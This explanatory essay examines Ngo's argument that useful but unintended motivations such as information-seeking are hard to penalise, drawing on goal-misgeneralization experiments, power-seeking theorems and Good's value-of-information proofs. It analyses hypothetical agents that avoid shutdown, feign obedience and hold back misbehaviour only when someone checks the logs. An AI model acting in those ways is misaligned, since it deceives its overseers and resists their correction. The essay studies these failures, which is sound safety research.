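# Training environments where more information lowers reward, and why useful but unintended motivations are hard to penalise

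## The argument and its premises

In reinforcement learning, a training process scores an AI agent's actions and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Agents trained this way can end up pursuing things their builders never intended. The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent with a low score whenever it acts on an unwanted motive. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that the motives an agent is most likely to pick up are the hardest to penalise, because they help with almost every task. For example, he wrote that it is particularly hard to design a training environment in which access to more information leads to lower reward.

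### Rewards, policies and what an agent wants

An agent might be trained to answer research questions using documents. In each round of training, it receives a question and a folder of documents, opens any number of them, and writes an answer. A grader gives the answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. Here the policy is a neural network, and training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that choices that led to high reward become more frequent.

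After training, the network's behaviour depends on its internal workings and no longer on the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) puts this point at the centre of its analysis. So the reward need not be what the agent wants. In Ngo's argument, a motivation is whatever inside the policy makes it steer towards some kind of outcome across varied situations.

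Suppose the research agent opens many files. It may do so only because files help it answer, in which case its desire for information is instrumental. Or it may have come to want information for its own sake, which is a final desire. On an ordinary training question, both kinds of agent read the folder, write the same answer and score 1. When the answer is already settled and an unopened folder remains, only the agent with the instrumental desire stops. Ngo makes the same distinction about power. He told Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that by a misaligned system he roughly means one that seeks power, either as a means to some other goal that humanity would not want or as an end in itself.

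The grader itself may be flawed. If it gives a reward of 1 to any answer that sounds confident, the agent will learn to sound confident. Researchers call this outer misalignment, a failure in the reward itself. Inner misalignment occurs when an agent acquires motivations that differ from the objective it was trained on, which can happen even when the grader is perfect. Hubinger and colleagues introduced both terms to describe networks that search internally over possible plans and score them against an objective of their own. Later usage is broader. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the terms to any policy that consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome.

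Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of how an agent could learn an unintended goal. The agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the red objects.

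### Ngo's passage

Ngo's report defends four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. The passage about penalties belongs to the third claim. Inner misalignment is likely, Ngo argues there, when the training environment contains subgoals that consistently help an agent score highly, and he names gathering resources, gathering information and gaining power. If agents reliably earn more after achieving such a subgoal, training might select for agents that care about it for its own sake. (These are the subgoals that the literature calls instrumentally convergent, meaning that they serve almost any final goal.)

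He then considers whether trainers could fix this by adding examples on which an agent with misaligned goals behaves differently from an aligned one, and scoring the difference. For the research agent, these would be questions on which an agent that wants information for its own sake does worse than one that wants to answer. In principle, enough such examples would separate the two.

Agents with different motivations can behave the same way. Ngo's example is an agent that obeys people only to avoid being shut down. As long as disobedience would lead to a shutdown, this agent does everything a sincerely obedient agent would do and earns the same reward. To distinguish the two, a trainer would need an episode in which the agent could disobey without being shut down and knew it.

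Ngo argues that the remedy is hard to supply because examples that target a particular motivation take far more work to produce than data that can be mass-produced. A script can extract ten thousand factual questions from an encyclopedia, but a person has to devise each question that would reveal a hidden desire for files. He also sees three further difficulties. First, by default nobody knows which unwanted motivations are forming, so nobody knows which to target. Second, the motivations most likely to form are also the most robustly useful, meaning that they raise reward in most of the environments an agent trains on, whatever the task. Third, the most worrying goals are large in scale, and large-scale situations are the hardest to stage, in simulation or in the real world. A trainer cannot, for example, give the research agent a few thousand practice runs at controlling a country's archives.

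Better tools for looking inside networks would reduce trainers' ignorance about motives, although Ngo told Filan in 2022 that he was rather pessimistic about such tools keeping pace with the most advanced models. Richer simulators would ease the problem of scale. Neither would help much with robust usefulness, because a trainer who knew exactly which motive was forming, and had the budget to build any situation, would still have to find one in which acting on that motive lowers reward. Ngo's remark about information therefore deserves more attention than the single sentence he gave it in the report. He offered no proof and did not say what he counted as access.

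### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training tends to instil motivations that raise reward across most tasks.
2. A penalty removes a motivation only through situations in which acting on it earns less than acting on the intended one.
3. For robustly useful motivations such situations are rare and hard to build, and information is the extreme case.
4. Where trainers do build them, the agent may learn something narrower than the trainers intended.

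The 2020 passage states premise 3 and assumes premises 1 and 2. Ngo's later work states premise 4 explicitly. The conclusion, that penalties are a poor way to remove this sort of motivation, needs premises 1 and 2 and either premise 3 or premise 4. A trainer who finds an easy way to make more information lower reward therefore has not refuted the conclusion, because the agent may still learn too little from the penalty.

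**Premise 1** is hard to dispute in a weak form, since training favours whatever correlates with reward. Ngo and colleagues adopt it as their main heuristic, saying that policies are more likely, other things being equal, to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They add that many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training could keep reinforcing this as a goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a small experimental example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It earned reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The experimenters then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys opened nothing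 and the detour delayed its reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that slightly conflating instrumental and terminal goals can produce severe misalignment when an environment has two properties: the agent cannot visit the high-reward states often, and it can often visit other states that lead to reward later but give well below average reward themselves. The research agent's environment looks rather like this, because the agent can give a right answer only once per question but can always read another file.

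The same experiments by Langosco and colleagues also provide contrary evidence. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, they always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running right is not robustly useful. It happened to work in one family of levels and seems to have been easier to learn than "get the coin". If ease of learning decides which motivations form, how widely useful they are may matter less than Ngo supposes. The strongest evidence against premise 1 would be an agent that trains on a broad mix of tasks, relies on a particular means in nearly all of them, and still drops it as soon as it stops earning reward.

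**Premise 2.** If two motivations produce the same conduct, they earn the same reward, so training on that reward cannot favour one over the other. A distinguishing environment is a training situation in which the intended motivation earns more reward than a given unintended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal on each level, or configuration of the environment. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never supplies a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

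They then prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and let ε be the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training and pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards. This policy loses nothing on levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 on each level that does, so its average loss is at most α.

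Suppose that one question in 200 would expose the research agent's desire for files, and that training stops within 1 per cent of the best score. The desire then lowers the score by at most half a per cent, so it survives training. If nine in ten situations after training expose it, and the agent can lose more than half the available reward in each by acting on it, its average loss may exceed 0.45 of the available reward. The theorem shows that a policy like this exists. Whether training would find it depends on learning biases that Abdel Sadek and colleagues left out of the model.

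Premise 2 holds for penalties on behaviour but not for training in general. Hubinger and colleagues discuss selecting networks partly by their internal workings, and Ngo notes in his own report that a training score can depend on a network's internal representations as well as its outputs. The premise would not apply if a method could change what an agent wants without changing its behaviour, or if unwanted motives were found to fade under training that never exposes them.

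Most of the dispute is about **premise 3**. The red-door case is easy to fix by painting some of the doors blue. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. So where distinguishing environments are easy to build, a modest number of them can help a lot.

*Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a critical reading of Ngo's report, contrasts learned motivations that are too specific with ones that are too general. An animal that has only met red fruit learns a rule that is too specific, and a wider range of fruit would correct it. Seeking influence is more general than almost anything a trainer would reward, and a wider range of tasks keeps reinforcing it. The same seems true of seeking information. An agent that likes reading files opens the whole folder, ignores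 whatever is useless and writes the right answer, so adding irrelevant files does not hurt it. For an ideal decision-maker, an observation that carries no penalty, changes nothing else and may be ignored provably cannot lower the best expected reward.

Trainers can subtract reward for each file the agent reads, set a deadline, or put some files off limits. In each case, an agent that reads everything will score lower. Whether this refutes Ngo depends on a distinction he doesn't draw, between having information available and the act of getting it, because the per-file penalty applies to the act.

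Ngo has never claimed that environments where more information lowers reward are impossible. In a 2021 discussion under his post, he told a commenter that there are definitely cases where being smarter leaves an agent worse off in expectation. His example was Omega, the near-infallible predictor from philosophers' thought experiments, penalising all smart agents. He doubted only that extra computing power or memory would be a handicap across a whole range of environments, unless someone had chosen the range to produce that result or the addition had led the agent to think badly. The exchange was about intelligence, but the claim about information has the same structure.

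An easy way to create situations in which the information itself lowers reward would weaken premise 3, as would evidence that penalising the agent for acquiring information is enough to remove its desire for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume something close to the first. Their preferred method uses an adversary that keeps choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The method needs no advance knowledge of the proxy goal, which partly answers Ngo's worry about unknown motives. But it assumes that trainers can produce levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and can score them correctly.

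**Premise 4.** Suppose the trainers penalise the research agent whenever it opens personnel files. It might lose its motivation to seek out files, or it might learn only to avoid personnel files, perhaps only when someone is checking the logs. Conditional suppression means holding back a behaviour only in situations that resemble those where it was penalised, and it scores just as well with the grader. Ngo and colleagues suggest that policies might learn the misaligned goals that correlate best with reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails. They also warn that penalising misbehaviour can reward subtler misbehaviour. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* raises the same concern that punishing the forms of influence-seeking people recognise might select for forms they do not.

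The CoinRun result is not evidence against this. The 2 per cent of altered levels resembled the later test levels, so the agent never had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of situation. A counterexample would be an agent that was penalised for one kind of needless information gathering and then also stopped other kinds that nobody had penalised, in situations that nobody was monitoring.

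## What makes a behaviour robustly useful

A behaviour is robustly useful if it raises reward on most of an agent's training tasks and its average gain is big enough to affect what the agent learns. The average gain is the reward the agent earns with the behaviour minus the reward it earns without it, averaged over all the training tasks.

Suppose the research agent trains on 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, reading the folder raises its chance of a right answer from 30 to 80 per cent. On 80 the files make no difference, and on the other 20 they mislead the agent and lower its chance by 10 percentage points. Reading therefore helps on 90 per cent of questions, and its average gain is 0.448 out of a full reward of 1. The agent might also learn to give the latest year in the folder whenever a question asks for a year. If this trick raises its chance by 50 percentage points on 50 questions and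 makes no difference on the rest, it helps on 5 per cent of questions and its average gain is 0.025. Training may well instil both habits, but only reading is robustly useful.

To be robustly useful, a behaviour has to raise reward by enough as well as on a large share of tasks. Correct spelling might raise reward by a thousandth on nearly every question, but a training process that stops within 1 per cent of the best score could still fail to teach it. A large share also means little unless the tasks differ from one another, and the levels of CoinRun hardly did.

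### Useful in training or useful to the agent

Robust usefulness resembles instrumental convergence, a thesis the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that some things raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that goal-directed AI systems would tend to have certain basic drives, such as self-protection. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) surveys the later literature and finds self-preservation, resource acquisition, power-seeking and self-improvement among the usual candidates.

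Ngo distinguishes robust usefulness from instrumental convergence in a footnote to his report. Robust usefulness concerns which subgoals earn reward on the tasks used to train an agent, while instrumental convergence concerns what would help the agent achieve the goals it ends up with after deployment. A subgoal can be convergent without being robustly useful if training offers no chance to pursue it. Ngo's example is self-improvement, which would help an agent do nearly anything it wanted, but which few training environments allow and some of those may penalise. The research agent can't rewrite its own network between questions, so its training never rewards it for trying.

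A behaviour can also be useful throughout training but serve very few goals outside it. For example, if a script marks the answers, writing them in a format the script can read raises reward on every question. Ngo's worry about penalties therefore depends on what an environment makes possible and rewards, which a trainer partly controls. The trainer has much less control over which behaviours would serve an agent's goals in the wider world.

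An agent may not pursue something that would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what would help agents achieve their goals with a claim about what agents will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that we can't infer from a tendency to pursue power how much power an agent would pursue, or at what cost to others. Similarly, an agent that reads because reading helps may still respect restrictions on what it reads.

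### Counting the rewards that favour open options

Turner and his co-authors tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. A small decision tree illustrates the core of their argument. An agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Only the outcomes carry reward, and the agent cannot go back.

Suppose the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Going left leads only to A, so it is best only in the 6 assignments where A gets the 4. Keeping the other three outcomes open by going right is best in the remaining 18, or three quarters of the assignments, whatever the outcomes are.

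To find the average gain, suppose each outcome's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Going left earns 0.5 on average. Going right earns the largest of three such numbers, which averages 0.75. The option-keeping branch therefore has an average gain of 0.25, along with its share of 75 per cent.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalise this to environments with finitely many states in which an agent moves around and collects reward over time. They define the power of a state s as

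POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the most total reward an agent can collect starting from s, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the definition subtracts because the agent can't control it. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform random rewards, the left branch of the tree has a power of 0.5 and the right branch 0.75.

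They then prove that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reassigning a given function's rewards to different states. If the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and the agent has no other route into either, then at least as many of these versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. In the proof, whenever A has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right optimal. This pairs each assignment that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left.

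Shutdown, like outcome A, is a state from which an agent can reach no other state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions on those states favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's normal score.

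The theorem gives a reason to expect keeping options open to be useful in a high share of tasks, but a trainer doesn't choose tasks at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others. For example, a trainer who wants the agent to stop on request can give outcome A a reward of 4 every time.

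Thorstad challenges the use of state counts by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Similarly, in the small tree, a trainer could split A into ten outcomes that differ only in the colour of a light on the powered-down machine, and left would then win for 10 in every 13 assignments. If real agents would choose left because of this change, the danger would be easy to fix. I think a capable agent is much more likely to treat the ten outcomes as one, which means that the number of outcomes helps predict its behaviour only when they differ in ways that matter to the task.

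*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample to the idea that more power is always the better choice. At one fork, the first action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Because the average (power) and the count (how often an action is optimal) can rank actions differently, judging whether a behaviour is robustly useful requires both.

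The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over but leave the proof to future work. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, which matters even more for Ngo's example because such an agent has nothing to find out. For a fixed set of questions, the optimal policy would have every answer built in and would never open a file. So the theorem supports the claim that survival and open options are useful, but has no bearing on whether gathering information is.

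### Why general agents need knowledge

A different set of proofs, about world models, supports the claim that information is useful. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use this term for many kinds of model, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. In the proofs, a world model is an approximation of how the environment works, for example, an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

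Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive goals made up of several steps, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm". Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

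√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 50 steps and about 0.011 for goals with 5,000. The policy of an agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore encode a good deal about its environment.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, an agent using a machine with an unreliable lever might have to commit either to the lever working at least 30 times in 50 pulls or to it working fewer than 30 times. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to be met, so its choice is evidence of how reliable the lever is. Repeating the choice with different thresholds narrows down the probability that the lever works on a given pull.

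Richens and colleagues assume a finite, fully observed environment whose rules stay the same and in which every state is reachable from every other. They show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided that the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment.

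An earlier proof, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), shows that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

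The conditions are demanding, because the agent must cope with every mixture of a broad class of changes to the environment's variables, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its reward, as when a doctor only classifies patients by risk. The result holds for almost all such environments, except finely tuned ones. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete models.

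These results show that an agent needs knowledge to be generally competent, but not that a competent agent seeks information. Training can build the knowledge into the network, and the agent may then have no urge to learn more. Medical school similarly gives the doctor an understanding of drugs, but opening a particular patient's chart is a separate act. Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

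### What an environment can charge for

A trainer can penalise a useful behaviour only if the environment can make it lose more reward than it gains. The behaviours usually proposed as robustly useful differ a good deal in how easily an environment can do this.

| Behaviour | How a trainer can make it costly | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | Make them scarce, charge for storage or add a rival who needs them | Gathering on a large scale is hard to stage |
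| Keeping options open | Set deadlines or pay more for early commitment | Flexibility helps in many real tasks |
| Self-preservation | Give a high reward for stopping on request | The agent may recognise a staged shutdown |
| Influencing people | Mark down flattery and pressure | Someone has to notice, and a swayed grader gives higher marks |
| Gathering information | Charge per file, set deadlines or put files off limits | The charge applies to reading, while knowledge already gained stays useful |

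Influence over people may be the hardest of these to detect, because the person who should penalise it may be the one being influenced. But a trainer who detects it can subtract as much reward as they like. Gaining information is harder to penalise, even when the trainer sees everything the agent does.

Resources differ most clearly from information because they can run out or be tied up. A key that opens one chest cannot open another, and money spent on one task is gone when the next task arrives. If two agents need the same computer, one has to wait. Using resources therefore has a downside in ordinary tasks, without any special effort by the trainer. A fact doesn't run out, so the research agent can use the date of a treaty in a thousand answers, and another agent can use it at the same time.

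This difference has a limit. If an agent can carry a spare key without any burden and throw it away at will, the key won't lower its best attainable reward either. The statistician I. J. Good proved the corresponding result for free information. Information differs from other resources because it rarely stops being free on its own. Spare keys soon take up space, or somebody else wants them, whereas a few more facts in an agent's memory usually cause no problems.

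Gathering too much information is also easier to justify than gathering too many resources. In the maze with keys and chests, anyone could count the chests and see that the surplus keys were useless. The research agent often can't tell whether a file is useless until it has read it. Opening a file that turns out to be empty may have been the right decision, and a trainer who penalises it will also discourage sensible research. To expose a desire for information for its own sake, the trainer needs a file that the agent already knows is worthless, and must give an agent that only wants to answer the question a reason to leave that file closed.

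Fourie doubts that we should aim to eliminate instrumental goals. He draws on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, that certain conditions must hold if a thing is to serve a certain end. People impose ends on AI systems through design, training and deployment, and an end that takes a long time to achieve in a complicated environment will require some means. On this view, tendencies such as acquiring resources are features to manage, not faults that technical fixes can remove. Fourie also allows that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact in ways that produce it even though the imposed end doesn't require it.

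This is surely right about the use of information. Nobody wants a research agent that has no interest in files, and the proofs about world models suggest that an agent can't be generally capable without knowledge. Sensible management would limit which files the agent opens and how long it spends on them. But hypothetical necessity covers only what the end requires. An agent that keeps reading after it has settled the answer is no longer serving the end its trainers gave it, so the need to read for research doesn't explain or excuse a desire to read for its own sake.

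## Why free information cannot lower the reward of an ideal agent

An agent that reads more than it needs loses reward only if the reading itself lowers its reward or the extra information makes its answers worse. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), I. J. Good proved that free information cannot make an ideal agent's answers worse on average. An observation is free information if obtaining it does not itself lower reward, it changes nothing else in the situation, and the agent can ignore it. The value of information is the best expected reward an agent can attain with an observation minus the best it can attain without it, and Good showed that this value is never negative when the information is free.

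### Good's theorem

Suppose the research agent faces a question with two possible answers, A and B. On questions of this kind, A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. In this example, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one earns nothing. Without any files, the agent does best by always answering A, which gives it an expected reward of 6.

The agent may also open a file that points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. The table below splits the expected reward of each answer by what the file shows.

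| | File points to A | File points to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Agent answers B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

The 4.8, for example, comes from cases where A is right and the file points to A. These make up 48 per cent of all cases (0.6 × 0.8), and each earns 10.

An agent that leaves the file closed has to give the same answer in both columns, so it can expect at most 6, the total of the better row. An agent that opens the file can choose a row for each column. It answers A when the file points to A and B when the file points to B, so it expects 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, which is 2 more than it could expect without opening the file.

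The general proof works in the same way for any number of states, actions and results. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, P(e | s) the probability that the observation has result e in that state, and R(a, s) the reward for action a in that state. The entry in the table for action a and result e is

f(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) R(a, s).

Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e).

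The right-hand side is the best expected reward without looking, because the agent has to choose one action, whose expected reward is the sum of its row. The left-hand side is the best expected reward with looking. After seeing result e, an ideal agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. That expected reward times the probability of seeing e is the largest entry in column e.

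An agent that looks can still act as if it had not. Let a\* be the best action without looking. If the agent looks and then chooses a\* whatever it sees, it earns exactly what it would have earned without looking. An ideal agent instead chooses the best action for each result, which is at least as good as a\* because a\* is still available. Adding up over all the results gives the inequality.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this step to choosing a tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income from a fixed menu of tax regimes will do at least as well choosing a regime for each US state separately as choosing one for the whole country, since it could always choose the same regime for every state.

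The gain is zero exactly when one action is among the best after every possible result. This happens in the example if the file is right only 60 per cent of the time. Answering A is then the best choice when the file points to A and as good as answering B when it points to B, so the agent can always answer A, and its expected reward stays at 6. A file that is always right raises the expected reward to 10.

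A file that is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the agent can assume the opposite. Reading a folder full of misleading files therefore won't lower the reward of an ideal agent that knows how often they mislead.

Skyrms explains the result with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*. For the question above, let p be the agent's probability that the answer is A. Its best expected reward is 10p when p is above one half and 10(1 − p) when p is below, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at 5. Opening the file moves p up or down from 0.6, but the average of the possible new values is still 0.6. The expected reward after opening the file is therefore the height at p = 0.6 of a straight line joining the two new points on the V. The 80 per cent file moves p to about 0.86 or 0.27. These points lie on different arms, so the line passes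 above the V, and its height at p = 0.6 is 8, compared with 6 for the V. The 60 per cent file moves p to about 0.69 or exactly 0.5. Both points lie on the same arm, so the line follows the V and the agent gains nothing. With other rewards the graph has a different shape, but it always bends upwards or runs straight, so the line can never pass below it.

Good's theorem is about averages, so reading the file can still hurt in a particular case. With the 80 per cent file, there is a 12 per cent chance that A is right but the file points to B. The agent then loses 10 that it would have earned without reading. There is also a 32 per cent chance that B is right and the file points to B, and the agent then gains 10 by reading. A trainer could pick out the misleading cases and show that information lowered the reward in every one. But an agent trained only on those cases would do best by choosing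 the opposite of what the file suggested.

### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given only its jockey's name, and another given everything relevant to the race. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer to bet using the second probability if both follow correctly from their evidence.

In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces Good's answer to several earlier writers. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note in the 1920s, which Skyrms found in an archive in 1986. Leonard Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good's proof uses Savage's theory of rational choice.

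In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two arguments about a person placing a series of bets. In one, the bettor's probabilities match how often the events occur, and more evidence never lowers the bettor's actual gains. In the other, the probabilities are only the bettor's degrees of belief, and more evidence never lowers the gains the bettor expects.

This difference matters for training because a grader rewards what the agent does, not what it expected to earn. An agent with mistaken beliefs about its files may expect reading them to help, but lose reward by doing so. To turn Good's theorem into a claim about reward, we have to use the training environment's probabilities instead of the agent's, as in Hosiasson's argument about actual gains.

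Good also considered the objection that he had only shown why people should gather new evidence, not why they should use the evidence they already have. He replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the same proof covers it. His theorem therefore applies to remembering an old file as well as to opening a new one, as long as both are free.

### Comparing two sources of information

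Good compared having some information with having none. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) had already answered the more general question of when one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision problem. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces results with given probabilities in each state of the world, which includes the 80 per cent file.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem as an equivalence between three conditions on a pair of experiments, X and Y:

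- Y is a garbled version of X, meaning that someone could produce Y's results by adding random noise to X's results, without knowing anything else about the state.
- Any strategy that an agent could carry out with Y, it could also carry out with X.
- Every ideal agent does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever its prior beliefs and whatever the rewards.

For example, someone could turn the 80 per cent file into the 60 per cent file by reversing what it shows one time in three. An agent with the 80 per cent file could do this itself, and so copy anything an agent with the 60 per cent file does. The less reliable file therefore cannot be the better one to have, whatever the questions or rewards.

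Good's theorem is the special case in which Y is a blank page. A blank page is a garbled version of every file, because anyone can produce one by discarding the file's contents.

The converse also holds. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if Y is not a garbled version of X, there is some decision problem in which an agent does strictly better with Y than with X. If X is the blank page, this means that any file whose contents depend at all on the true state is strictly useful for some task. The 60 per cent file was worth nothing when both right answers paid 10. If a right answer of B pays 15 instead, an agent without the file still expects 6, but an agent that follows the file expects 7.2, so the file is worth 1.2.

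Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. If one file gives the year of a treaty and another gives the city where the parties signed it, neither is a garbled version of the other, and which is more useful depends on the question. Swapping one file for another can therefore lower an ideal agent's reward, but adding a file to a folder can't, because the agent still has everything it had before. Ngo's phrase "access to more information" fits adding a file, so the theorem applies.

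### Agents that act over many steps

An observation may become useful only long after the agent makes it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot replacing the control board in an unfamiliar appliance. The robot has to look at the cables before it unplugs them, because it can't see the original arrangement afterwards. Hundreds of steps later, it needs that observation to put each cable back.

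They prove a version of Good's theorem for this kind of agent. Suppose the agent has to choose an action at step t. Let H be the part of its history that it can use for this choice, and let H⁺ be the same history with some extra observations added. Let Q(H, a) be the expected future reward if the agent takes action a knowing H and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. In its simplest form, their Proposition 3 is

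E[maxₐ Q(H⁺, a)] ≥ E[maxₐ Q(H, a)],

where E averages over the histories the agent might have.

The proof starts with the action that is best given H alone. Its expected reward given H is the average of its expected rewards over everything the extra observations might turn out to be, because seeing them doesn't change what the action does. Once the agent has the extra observations, its best action is at least as good as that action, so the agent's expected reward is at least as high on average. This is Good's argument, with all future reward in place of a single payoff, and Strauss and colleagues describe it as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

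The proposition leaves out what the agent loses by getting the information. It holds the agent's behaviour before step t fixed and compares what the agent can do at step t when it has more of its history with what it can do when it has less. If the robot drains its battery while inspecting the cables, the comparison doesn't include that loss. For memory retrieval, Strauss and colleagues do subtract a fixed amount for each memory the agent recalls, so the largest set of memories is no longer always the best.

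Their pilot experiment gives a small example of how useful keeping information can be. In a simple simulated environment, an agent had to act on a cue it had seen earlier, although its network could take in only the last few steps. One agent without a retrieval system learned to wait for a number of steps that depended on the cue, which let it recover the cue later from the timing. Limiting an agent's memory may therefore not stop it from carrying information forward if the task rewards doing so.

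### Which observations can be useful

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how a trainer can use a causal influence diagram to find which observations could raise the reward, without working out every probability. The diagram represents the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant facts as points, with arrows showing what affects what. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent sees that fact before acting.

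An observation has positive value if removing its arrow to the decision lowers the best expected reward. The same test applies to a fact that the agent doesn't yet see, once an arrow from that fact to the decision has been added. Removing the arrow can't raise the best expected reward, for the reason Good gave, so the value of an observation is always positive or zero.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that race affects which high school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of their education, and that education affects grades, while gender affects none of these. The high school can therefore help the model predict grades, but gender can't.

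In general, an observation can have positive value only if some path connects it to the part of the reward that the decision affects, and nothing blocks that path. A path can be blocked in two ways:

- It passes through something the agent already takes into account, either as a link in a causal chain or as a common cause. Once the university knows an applicant's high school, learning the applicant's race adds nothing in this diagram.
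- It passes through a common effect that the agent knows nothing about. A storm and an illness might each delay an envoy. If they are otherwise unrelated, hearing about the storm tells the agent nothing about the illness unless it also knows that the envoy was late.

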